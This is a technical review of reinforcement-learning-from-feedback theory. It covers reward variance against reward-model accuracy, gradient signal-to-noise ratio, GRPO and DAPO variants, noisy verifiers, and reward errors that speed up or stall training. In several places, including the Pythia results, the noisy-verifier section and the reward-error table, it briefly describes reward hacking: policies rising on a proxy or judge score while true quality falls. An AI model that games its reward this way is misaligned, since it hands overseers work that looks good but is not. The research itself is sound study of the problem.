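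Theorem 3 shows that the better of two reward models can depend on the policy, even when the policies start with the same expected ground-truth reward. Each reward model gives +1 to a single good output and −1 to everything else, but they favour different outputs. As with any rewards of +1 and −1, the reward variance is $4p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the probability of the favoured output, so it is 0.84 at $p=0.3$ and 0.000004 at $p=10^{-6}$. A policy that often produces the first output and almost never the second therefore learns quickly from the first reward model and very slowly from the second. For a policy that often produces the second output and almost never the first, the second reward model is better.

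### An example with three outputs

Consider a tabular policy with three possible outputs and two candidate reward models.

| Output | Initial probability | True reward | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly. Model 2 wrongly ranks B above C, so its accuracy is 67% if the three pairs count equally. But Model 1 gives nearly equal rewards to the two outputs that the policy usually produces, so its reward variance is only about 0.0098, compared with 0.236 for Model 2.

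Multiplying each probability by the advantage gives the gradients.

| Reward used | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Gradient for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.0107 | 0.0009 | 0.0098 |
| Model 2 | −0.2370 | 0.2360 | 0.0011 |
| True reward | −0.1230 | 0.1151 | 0.0080 |

When training follows one of the first two rows, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the dot product of that row and the last row. The rate is 0.0015 under Model 1 and 0.0563 under Model 2, so the true reward initially rises about 38 times faster under the less accurate model. It also rises about twice as fast under Model 2 as it does when training on the true reward, which separates A and B by only 0.5.

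Scale explains only part of the difference. Multiplying Model 1's rewards by 4.9 would give it the same reward variance as Model 2, but the true reward would still rise nearly eight times faster under Model 2. About 98% of Model 1's variance comes from C, which the policy writes 1% of the time. An output this rare can add noticeably to the variance while adding little to the gradient. Reward variance sets an upper limit on the gradient, but the gradient can be well below it.

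The bound on training time is loose here too. For a tabular policy and one prompt, the time to raise the expected reward by $\gamma$ is at least $2(1-e^{-\gamma/2})/\sqrt{\text{Var}[r]}$. For a rise of 0.1, the bound is 0.98 units of time under Model 1 and 0.20 under Model 2. The actual times, found by solving the training equations numerically without a KL penalty, are about 56 and 1.7.

The same calculation shows what happens later.

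| Time | True reward under Model 1 | True reward under Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Model 2 gives its highest reward to B, so the policy settles on B and the true reward stays at about 0.5. Under Model 1, C takes about 55 units of time to go from 1% to 5% of outputs, but only about 17 more to reach 50%, because its gradient grows with its probability. The true reward under Model 1 overtakes that under Model 2 at a time of about 70. Which reward model gives the better result therefore depends on when training stops, and practitioners usually stop RLHF after a few epochs to limit reward hacking.

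The ranking of the two models also depends on the starting policy, as in Theorem 3. If B starts at 0.01 and C at 0.39, the reward variances become 0.238 for Model 1 and 0.065 for Model 2, and the true reward initially rises about twice as fast under Model 1.

### The Pythia experiment

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers from AlpacaFarm. Since human judgements are expensive, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and used 80% of them to train reward models and the rest to train the policy.

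The experiments used six reward models. Five were trained on pairs of outputs labelled by ArmoRM: one only on pairs of the policy's own outputs, one only on outputs already in UltraFeedback, and three on a mixture. The sixth was ArmoRM with its rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, which kept it perfectly accurate but made it flat on those prompts. The policy was then trained with RLOO, sampling two outputs per prompt, and each run was repeated three times.

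| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on policy outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Accurate but flat | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

These variances are comparable only because Razin and colleagues normalised the rewards. They sampled ten outputs for each of 500 prompts, computed a single mean and standard deviation over all 5,000 rewards, and used them to shift and scale every reward. The overall variance is then 1, and the reward variance is the share of it that lies between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which can't guide training because an advantage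 compares answers to the same prompt. A proxy can therefore have a higher reward variance than the ground truth even though both have the same overall variance.

The normalisation also explains why Razin and colleagues flattened only half of the prompts. If they had multiplied every reward by 0.001, the normalisation would have cancelled the change. With half of the prompts flattened, a single divisor cannot restore the gaps on those prompts without also enlarging the gaps on the others. An average variance of 0.111 therefore means about 0.22 on the untouched prompts and practically zero on the rest, so the policy learned effectively nothing from half of the training prompts. They report that other percentages and scaling factors gave similar trends.

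Training with the flat reward model raised the ground-truth reward significantly more slowly than training with the less accurate ones, as Theorem 2 suggests. In the first couple of epochs, a proxy raised the ground-truth reward faster than training directly on ArmoRM. The proxies lost this advantage with longer training, because the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. For the same ground-truth reward, accurate reward models moved the policy less far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence.

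### How much the correlations show

After one epoch, the gain in ground-truth reward had a correlation of 0.834 with the initial reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The highest correlation, 0.940, was with an average of reward variance and accuracy, where accuracy is the mean over both kinds of output.

These figures come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the flat one. The published rank correlations confirm this count, since a value such as −0.543 is possible with six untied items but not with five or seven. With six points, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, so the 0.834 is only just significant.

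The negative correlation for accuracy depends entirely on the flat model. Among the five trained reward models, reward variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs have a correlation of 0.999. Adding the flat model, which is artificial, changes this to −0.69. The five trained models therefore can't show whether variance or on-policy accuracy made training faster, because only the flat model separates the two.

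Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four other settings, all with the 1-billion-parameter version of Pythia. The table gives the ordinary correlations after one epoch.

| Setting | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and true gain | On-policy accuracy and true gain | Combined measure and true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.982 | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.941 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
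| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.662 | 0.259 | 0.050 | 0.286 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.887 | 0.391 | 0.264 | 0.732 |
| Pythia-1B, different normalisation | 0.936 | 0.279 | 0.416 | 0.808 |

Reward variance predicts the gain in proxy reward well in most settings, but the headline figure of 0.834 for the ground-truth reward is by far the highest of the five settings. The gap between the first two columns makes sense, because a strong gradient raises the proxy reward whether or not the proxy is accurate. The combined measure is more reliable, but it also fails in the third setting. Fine-tuning had made that policy's outputs resemble those in UltraFeedback, so the five trained reward models had similar variances, between 0.685 and 0.755.

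The last setting is harder to reconcile with the theory. It divides each reward model's scores by the square root of that model's average reward variance, so the average becomes 1 for every model. Theorem 1 depends on the reward model only through this average, so it gives no reason to expect any difference in speed. Yet the variances computed before normalisation still had a correlation of 0.936 with the proxy gain. Something beyond the average must matter, perhaps how the variance is spread across prompts.

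Razin and colleagues report that changing the learning rate or the KL coefficient did not noticeably affect the trends. Their theory uses exact gradients, but the experiments estimate each gradient from two outputs per prompt, so sampling noise may also have contributed to the slow runs.

### Different policies, different reward models

In a second set of experiments, Razin and colleagues used four publicly available reward models to train six policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families for two epochs each. They fine-tuned the policies marked "SFT" themselves, while Meta had already trained those marked "Instruct" to follow instructions. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward, with each reward model's RewardBench score in the header.

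| Policy | RM-Gemma-2B (65.4) | RM-Tulu-V2-8B (74.5) | GRM-Gemma-2-2B (88.4) | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B (90.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B SFT | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Pythia-2.8B SFT | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-1B SFT | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-3B SFT | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

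The best reward model depended on the policy. The model with the highest RewardBench score was best for four of the six policies, though for one of those four its lead was within the variation between runs. For Llama-3.2-1B SFT, the best was RM-Tulu-V2-8B, even though its RewardBench score was 16 points lower.

High reward variance was of little use without accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest proxy gain for every policy, but it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs and produced the lowest ground-truth gain for all four SFT policies.

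These results support the conclusion of Theorem 3 better than they support its explanation. In the theorem, the better reward model changes with the policy because the order of the reward variances changes. In the experiments, that order hardly changed. GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lowest variance and RM-Gemma-2B the highest for all six policies, and only the middle two ever swapped places. For Pythia-1B, GRM-Gemma-2-2B gave the largest gain even though its variance was the lowest, at 0.405 compared with 0.528 to 0.549 for the others.

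The results also depended on the training method. When Razin and colleagues replaced RLOO with GRPO for the three 1-billion-parameter policies, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on Llama-3.2-1B SFT. Its gain fell from 0.320 to 0.274, and the four reward models' gains were too close to rank.

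## Reward scale and noise in policy-gradient estimates

Razin and colleagues' proofs leave out sampling noise. When that noise shrinks along with the gradient, a larger learning rate makes up for low reward variance. Low reward variance causes a real loss of signal only when the noise shrinks less than the gradient does.

### Multiplying every reward by a constant

Multiplying every reward by $c$ multiplies each policy-gradient estimate by $c$, along with its mean and standard deviation, so the SNR stays the same. The reward variance changes by $c^2$. Without a KL penalty, dividing the learning rate by $c$ reproduces the original training run exactly, so a low reward variance that comes from this scaling reflects only the choice of units.

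With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$, rescaling the rewards can change the best policy, because that policy depends on the ratio of the rewards to $\lambda$. Dividing all rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimum as multiplying $\lambda$ by 10, so the designer has to divide $\lambda$ by 10 as well to keep the optimum the same.

Adam largely cancels a constant factor applied to all rewards, but it can't correct for the weak signal from a single prompt whose responses get similar rewards when rewards vary more for other prompts in the batch. GRPO can, because it divides each prompt's advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in that prompt's group.

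This limits what the Pythia experiment shows. Its flat reward model was ArmoRM with rewards multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. GRPO would have given those prompts almost the same advantages as the original ArmoRM, differing only because implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation. The experiment used RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation, and Razin and colleagues report GRPO runs only for the publicly available reward models. Their evidence that a policy trains slowly with an accurate but flat reward model therefore applies to methods that preserve the size of the reward gaps.

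### Noise in the three-output example

The tabular policy that writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 shows when the noise does matter. Take one sampled output and use the exact expected reward $V$ as the baseline. The gradient estimate for A's logit is

$$\big(r(y)-V\big)\big(\mathbb{1}[y=\text{A}]-0.6\big) ,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[y=\text{A}]$ is 1 if the output is A and 0 otherwise. Model 3 in the table gives one tenth of Model 2's rewards. The last column adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to every reward.

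| Reward model | Reward variance | Mean gradient | Standard deviation | SNR | SNR with reward noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (accurate) | 0.0098 | −0.0107 | 0.0582 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Model 2 (less accurate) | 0.2365 | −0.2370 | 0.1012 | 2.34 | 1.68 |
| Model 3 (Model 2 × 0.1) | 0.0024 | −0.0237 | 0.0101 | 2.34 | 0.24 |

Without reward noise, Model 3 has the lowest reward variance of the three and ties for the highest SNR. Model 1 has four times Model 3's variance, but nearly all of it comes from C, which the policy rarely writes. Model 1 needs about 163 samples to match the SNR that Model 2 gives with one. About half of all batches of 64 outputs contain no C, and in those batches the average gradient for A is less than half its true size. Updates to A go the right way despite the low SNR, because A has the lowest reward and so every estimate for its logit is negative. However,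 99% of these estimates are tiny and the rest are large.

With reward noise, Model 3 loses almost all of its advantage over Model 1. Its signal is ten times smaller than Model 2's, while the added noise is the same. Neither a larger learning rate nor GRPO's division helps, because both magnify the noise along with the signal. The measured reward variance would be misleading, because it rises from 0.0024 to 0.0424 and nearly all of the increase is noise. Such noise can come from a judge whose scores vary between calls. The gradients of other prompts in the same batch also act as noise that does not shrink when one prompt's rewards do.

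Roberts and Tedrake (2008), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found the same dependence in a simpler algorithm. Weight perturbation nudges all $N$ parameters by small random amounts and then moves them according to how the cost changed. Their SNR is a ratio of average squared lengths, comparing the part of the update along the true gradient with the part perpendicular to it. For normally distributed nudges of standard deviation $\sigma$, it is

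$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\varphi+3}{(N-1)(\varphi+1)}, \qquad \varphi = \frac{(J-b)^2+\sigma_v^2}{\sigma^2\,\|\nabla J\|^2} .$$

Here $J$ is the cost, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the random error in each measurement of the cost. With a perfect baseline and no measurement error, $\varphi$ is zero and the SNR is $3/(N-1)$, however small the gradient. With measurement error, shrinking the gradient tenfold makes $\varphi$ a hundred times larger. At very large $\varphi$ the SNR approaches $1/(N-1)$, the value for a random walk. The drop is only threefold because this SNR, like Rainforth and colleagues' directional version, does not depend on whether an update goes forwards or backwards.

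Roberts and Tedrake also checked whether SNR predicts learning. On quadratic cost functions with 2 to 10 parameters, the SNR and the reduction in cost after 100 updates both fell steadily as they added parameters.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

For a single prompt and a large group, dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO does, leaves the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, as *SocialRL* (2026) points out, because it scales the signal and the noise equally. The division does change how much weight each prompt gets in the overall gradient.

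*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives this effect for rewards that only record success or failure. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, GRPO with large groups maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of $p$. An improvement in $p$ therefore has a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} ,$$

which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Without the division, the gradient with respect to the log-odds of success is $p(1-p)$, so a prompt at 1% gets about one twenty-fifth of the gradient of a prompt at 50%. With the division, it gets about one fifth. Both objectives reach their maximum when the policy solves every prompt.

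In terms of reward variance, this partly remedies flat prompts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) treats the same reweighting as a bias towards very easy and very hard questions, and removes the division in its variant, Dr. GRPO. Extra weight on hard questions may be welcome, but it is harder to justify giving the same extra weight to questions the policy almost always answers correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports that removing the division raised scores by 0.06 on average for Llama 3.1 8B. That comparison covers one model and one kind of task, expressing uncertainty faithfully.

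In small groups, the standard deviation is itself random, and dividing by it can change more than the weights. In the three-output example, 92% of groups of eight contain no C. The rewards in these groups take at most two values, and B scores above A under both models, so GRPO computes identical advantages from the two models even though the gap between A and B is 0.02 under Model 1 and 1 under Model 2. This removes most of Model 1's early disadvantage. With reward noise of 0.2, however, the standard deviation of a group scored by Model 1 would mostly reflect noise, and GRPO would enlarge random differences between equally good outputs.

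### Groups with identical rewards

When all outputs in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no reward gradient. GRPO has nothing to rescale. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group of $N$ outputs contains both successes and failures:

$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N .$$

With eight outputs per group and a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups contain only failures. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups have identical rewards. If the success rate is 5%, doubling the group size to 16 lowers the share of all-failure groups to 44%.

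This differs from a flat objective because the exact gradient for such a prompt is not zero. If the estimator subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, its average over all groups is still the exact gradient times $(N-1)/N$. However, only a third of the groups contribute to the estimate, which makes it noisier. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that the advantage is biased within groups with mixed rewards, and that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove this bias. At a true success rate of 5%, for example, the average success rate in mixed groups of eight is about 15%, so correct answers look more common than they are.

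*DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses dynamic sampling to deal with identical rewards. It discards groups in which the answers are all right or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. The team had found that the share of prompts with only correct answers kept rising during training, leaving fewer useful groups per batch. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt. Adding dynamic sampling as the last of five changes raised its score on the AIME 2024 competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain of the five.

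Dynamic sampling helps because it draws extra samples. If only a third of groups are mixed, filling a batch with mixed groups takes about three times as many samples and gives an SNR higher by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ than an unfiltered batch of the same size. The discarded groups add nothing to the gradient, so an unfiltered batch three times as large would give the same gradient up to a constant factor. Dynamic sampling still has the advantage of adjusting the number of samples as training proceeds. *DAPO* also argues that the longest answers dominate generation time, so extra samples need not slow training.

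*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), however, found that with groups of eight, dynamic sampling raised the surrogate objective but not the accuracy on the task, and increased the computation needed for sampling. The higher surrogate value may partly be an artefact, because dynamic sampling removes groups with zero advantage, which would otherwise pull the average towards zero.

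*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size makes DAPO repeatedly discard hard prompts, which concentrates training on prompts of medium difficulty. It proposes adapting the number of samples to each prompt instead. At a success rate of 5%, the first correct answer takes 20 samples on average, so a group of eight will usually contain no correct answers.

A group with mixed rewards can also narrow the range of solutions the policy produces. Suppose the policy solves a prompt half of the time, and one unusual correct solution accounts for 1% of its outputs. By the formula of Plyusov and colleagues, the chance that a group has mixed rewards but misses this solution is 49% for two outputs, 92% for eight, 72% for 32 and 8% for 256. Medium-sized groups are therefore the most likely to reinforce common solutions at the expense of the rare one. In their experiments, increasing the group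 size from two to eight improved success on the first attempt but reduced the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. They reduced this loss by giving less weight to groups with many successes. For Qwen2.5-7B with groups of eight, this raised the average score over 256 attempts on mathematics problems from 64.1 to 70.3.

### Training with a noisy verifier

Two experiments from 2026 tested how much reward noise training can tolerate. Both used coding problems, where a verifier runs unit tests to check whether a program is correct. Both corrupted the verifier's results during training but not during evaluation.

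In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on 374 basic Python problems and evaluated it on 90 others. In the main experiment, they inverted all test results for a whole group of 16 programs with probability $q$. Inverting a group's rewards reverses the sign of its advantages without changing their size, so the expected advantage is multiplied by $1-2q$. If sampling noise already dominates, the noise hardly changes, and the SNR falls in about the same proportion. Restoring it then takes $1/(1-2q)^2$ times as many groups.

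| Noise rate $q$ | Expected advantage remaining | Equivalent share of a clean batch | Change in best validation score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 64% | −0.63 |
| 20% | 60% | 36% | −0.42 |
| 30% | 40% | 16% | −2.05 |
| 40% | 20% | 4% | −8.34 |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | −30.14 |

The clean runs reached a best score of 90.0. The calculated batch share falls fastest at first, to 36% at a noise rate of 20%, yet the scores barely change up to that point. This suggests that clean training used more samples than it needed. The calculation is approximate because GRPO clips large updates and the noise did not affect a fixed penalty for failing to produce a code block. That penalty can explain why the policy still improved from 48.7 to 59.9 with 50% noise.

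The tolerance at 20% is less certain than it appears in the table. Averaged over two late evaluations, the difference from clean training has a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. This interval reflects variation between training runs on the same 90 problems, but not the uncertainty from having so few problems.

The pattern of the noise mattered as well as its rate. Clean training reached a final score of 88.4. With 10% noise, the score was 88.3 when Plesner and colleagues inverted whole groups, 86.3 when they inverted the results of individual programs, and 85.2 when they inverted individual test results. Part of this difference may come from groups whose rewards are all identical, which contribute nothing to the gradient estimate. Inverting a whole group of failures leaves its rewards identical, so it still contributes nothing. Inverting 10% of program results independently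 gives a group of 16 failures at least one false success about 81% of the time, and GRPO then scales that random difference to the same size as a real one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked when noise merely slows learning and when it reverses it. They let $\text{TPR}$ be the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts and $\text{FPR}$ the share of incorrect programs that it accepts. For large groups, GRPO's expected advantage for a correct program exceeds that for an incorrect one by

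$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR} ,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. In their model of training, the success rate rises towards 100% whenever $J$ is positive, stays put at zero and falls when $J$ is negative. Noise that leaves $J$ positive changes only the speed.

The experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, which initially solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs after two passes through about 10,000 training problems.

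| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction near $J=0$ supports the theory, although the collapse at $J=-0.1$ is much more severe than expected for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues think that policies that are getting worse may write longer answers that exceed the length limit, which adds false negatives and lowers $J$ further. The runs were too short to show that noisy and clean training end at the same level.

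The two settings with $J=0.3$ differ because of $\sigma$. At the initial success rate, the formula gives an advantage gap of 1.56 when all errors are false negatives and 0.68 when all are false positives. A verifier that rejects most correct programs passes few, so the rewards vary little and GRPO's division by $\sigma$ enlarges the gap in reward between correct and incorrect programs.

*Rate or Fate?* estimates that training at $J=0.5$ takes about twice as many steps. This holds for the average path, but the extra steps also accumulate random error. To also keep the accumulated noise at its original level would take a smaller learning rate and about four times as many samples, for the same reason that the batch shares in Plesner and colleagues' experiment depend on $(1-2q)^2$.

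Plesner and colleagues lost almost nothing with 20% of verdicts inverted ($J=0.6$), while Rad and colleagues lost more than a quarter of the improvement at $J=0.7$. Rad and colleagues corrupted each program's verdict separately, which is the more harmful pattern. Training length probably matters too, because Plesner and colleagues' runs went through their small training set about 33 times, long enough for the noisy runs, which learned more slowly, to catch up with the clean ones.

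Random errors are also easier to average out than consistent ones. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model as judge, training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 87.1. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 70.4 and then fell, while the judge's rewards kept rising. This is consistent with reward hacking, but the experiment did not establish the cause. If the judge consistently accepted certain wrong programs, more samples would not have helped, because the expected gradient would still have pushed the policy towards those programs.

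### Signal-to-noise ratios measured during training

Few studies have measured gradient SNR in language models directly. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) did so for a looped language model, which passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing a token. The paper compared GRPO with RLTT, a method that also rewards the intermediate states, using eight answers per problem. The table gives the ratio of signal power to noise power on a logarithmic scale, where zero means the two are equal.

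| Benchmark | GRPO | RLTT |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | −14.7 | −15.3 |
| AIME 2024 | −15.1 | −11.8 |
| BeyondAIME | −16.8 | −13.8 |
| GSM8K | −12.0 | −17.0 |

Noise exceeded signal in the gradient estimates in every case. RLTT's estimates had a higher SNR than the other method's on the two sets of competition problems, but a lower one on GSM8K, which is easier.

A calculation in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) suggests two reasons why GRPO's signal-to-noise ratio can be low. The ratio falls when the success rate is close to 0 or 1, and also when successful and failed answers push the parameters in nearly the same direction. The second problem can occur even at a success rate of 50%, where the reward variance is highest.

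How much a low SNR slows training is a separate matter. *SPEED-RL* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from one update is at least

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\|\nabla J\|^2\left(1-\frac{1}{\text{SNR}}\right) ,$$

where $J$ is now the expected reward for one prompt and the SNR is again a ratio of powers. Both the size of the exact gradient and its reliability appear in the bound. Below an SNR of 1 the bound is negative, so it no longer guarantees any progress, but it does not rule progress out.

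Pernot and Retault (2026), in *Drowning in Routine*, measured signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and training speed for a small transformer in a maze of doors. Only some choices in the maze affected the reward, much as a coding agent makes a few important decisions among many routine steps. A GRPO-style estimator gives every step the same advantage, so routine steps add noise but no signal. A step-by-step estimator gives routine steps an advantage of zero. When only one step in 51 mattered, the step-by-step estimator had 17.4 times the SNR at the start of training but reached the target reward only about 2.1 times as fast. When every step mattered, it had 2.3 times the SNR, but the two methods took about equally long.

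## Reward errors that speed up or slow down training

Consistent reward errors, unlike random ones, do not average out, but not all of them are harmful. Shang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that their effect can depend more on which outputs they affect than on how many errors there are. Some make no difference, and some help the policy reach a high ground-truth reward sooner.

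### Which errors matter

Each logit of a tabular policy changes at a rate equal to the output's probability times its advantage, so a reward error matters in proportion to how often the policy produces that output. The error's effect also depends on whether the output's proxy reward is above or below the policy's current average.

| Error in the proxy reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score, but still below the policy's average | Benign, because the output loses probability anyway |
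| Wrong score for an output the policy almost never writes | Benign, unless training is very long |
| Low score for a likely but mediocre output | Can speed up training |
| Middling score for a likely bad output | Can stall training |
| Top score for a bad output | Reward hacking |

The second row depends on training length. If rewards are between −1 and 1, the probability of any set of outputs can grow by a factor of at most $e^{4t}$ in time $t$. For a fixed training time, errors on sufficiently rare outputs therefore hardly change the final policy, but the probability below which an output is rare enough shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

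In the fourth row, the policy may spend most of its training producing a bad output that never has the highest proxy reward. This failure differs from reward hacking because a policy that fully optimised the proxy would stop producing that output.

### How a mediocre output traps the policy

Shang and colleagues illustrate the trap with five outputs. The best has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the other three have −1. In the hardest of their three starting cases, the policy initially produces the best output 5% of the time and the mediocre one 50%. The table compares training on the true reward with training on a proxy that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1.

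| Output | Initial probability | Advantage, true reward | Logit speed, true reward | Advantage, proxy | Logit speed, proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.050 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.400 | −0.1 | −0.050 |
| Each bad output | 0.15 | −1.0 | −0.150 | −0.1 | −0.015 |

Under the true reward, the mediocre output's logit rises eight times as fast as the best output's, because the mediocre output is ten times as likely and its advantage is nearly as large. Under a softmax, an output gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average of all the logits. Here that average rises at 0.135, faster than the best output's logit, so the best output becomes less likely.

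As the bad outputs disappear, the policy's average reward approaches 0.8 and the mediocre output's advantage shrinks to almost nothing. By then the best output is so rare that its logit barely moves. Solving the training equations shows that the best output's probability falls from 5% to about 0.02% before it recovers. It takes more than 30,000 units of time to reach 50%, compared with about ten under the proxy. Yet the proxy is the less accurate of the two, because it ties the mediocre output with each bad one and so gets three of the ten pairs wrong.

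Choosing the reward with the higher variance at the start of training would be a mistake here. The initial variance is 0.82 under the true reward and only 0.19 under the proxy, but under the true reward it then falls to about 0.0002 when the best output is at its rarest. The objective becomes flat because of how training has changed the policy. This is compatible with the theorem of Razin and colleagues, which guarantees nothing when initial variance is high.

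Shang and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalises the example. It considers one prompt, exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and gives each output a feature vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, so that each logit moves independently. There is one best output, one mediocre output with a positive reward, and a set of equally bad outputs with rewards of zero or less. The proxy matches the true reward except that it scores the mediocre output as low as the bad ones. If the best output starts with a small enough probability $\pi_0(y_\star)$, the time needed to come within a fixed distance of the highest true reward is

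$$\text{at least of order } \pi_0(y_\star)^{-14/13} \text{ under the true reward,} \qquad \text{at most of order } \pi_0(y_\star)^{-1} \text{ under the proxy.}$$

The difference between the two times can therefore be arbitrarily large, but their guaranteed ratio grows slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer increases that ratio only about threefold.

The theorem's starting conditions are also narrow. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, the bad outputs must start with a combined probability between 4% and 8%, and the best output must start with a probability below about one in a million. The five-output example meets neither condition and still shows the trap, so the conditions are probably requirements of the proof more than limits on where the problem occurs. The simulation also stalled when run with sampled gradients.

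### When outputs share parameters

Shang and colleagues also model the shared parameters of a language model, using feature vectors $\phi(y)$ that need not be at right angles. The logit of the best output then moves at the rate

$$\pi(y_\star)A(y_\star)\,\|\phi(y_\star)\|^2 + \sum_{z \ne y_\star} \pi(z)A(z)\,\langle \phi(z),\phi(y_\star)\rangle ,$$

where $A$ is the advantage and the inner product $\langle \phi(z),\phi(y_\star)\rangle$ measures similarity. If the mediocre output resembles the best one, raising the first also raises the second. If their features point in opposing directions, raising the first pushes the second down.

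They repeated the five-output simulation with a longer feature vector for the best output, keeping the starting probabilities and true rewards the same. When the inner product is zero, the best output's logit initially rises at 0.11. When it is about 1.06, the logit rises at 0.54, faster than the mediocre output's logit, and the policy learns the best output without stalling. When it is −1.06, the logit falls at 0.31, and the policy stalls for longer than it does with an inner product of zero. Shang and colleagues prove that, for some starting policies with a negative inner product, the true reward never rises above that of the mediocre output.

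High similarity can also reverse the advice about scoring mediocre outputs. When a mediocre output is similar enough to the best one, giving it a low reward also makes the best one less likely, and the policy never gets close to the highest true reward. Scoring a decent essay as worthless might help if the excellent answer takes a quite different approach, but hurt if the excellent answer is a polished version of the same essay. Reward scores alone don't show these similarities, so it is hard to introduce helpful errors on purpose.

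### Evidence from other methods

This trap was already known. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020) proved in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that gradient ascent on any expectation under a softmax is sensitive to the starting parameters, and they called this the softmax gravity well. Shang and colleagues add a proof of how long the delay can last and the idea that a reward error can prevent it.

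Changing the update rule can also prevent a policy from getting stuck on a second-best option. When a policy samples a bad output, the ordinary policy gradient lowers that output's logit and raises the others, mostly those of outputs that are already likely. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) gives such updates less weight, especially when the bad output is rare. In an example with three options worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1, and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, the ordinary gradient needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape the second-best option, while the modified one escaped much faster. The proof covers tabular policies, and a counterexample shows that the result can fail when parameters are shared. However, a small neural network trained on MNIST still recovered from bad starting points faster with the new rule.

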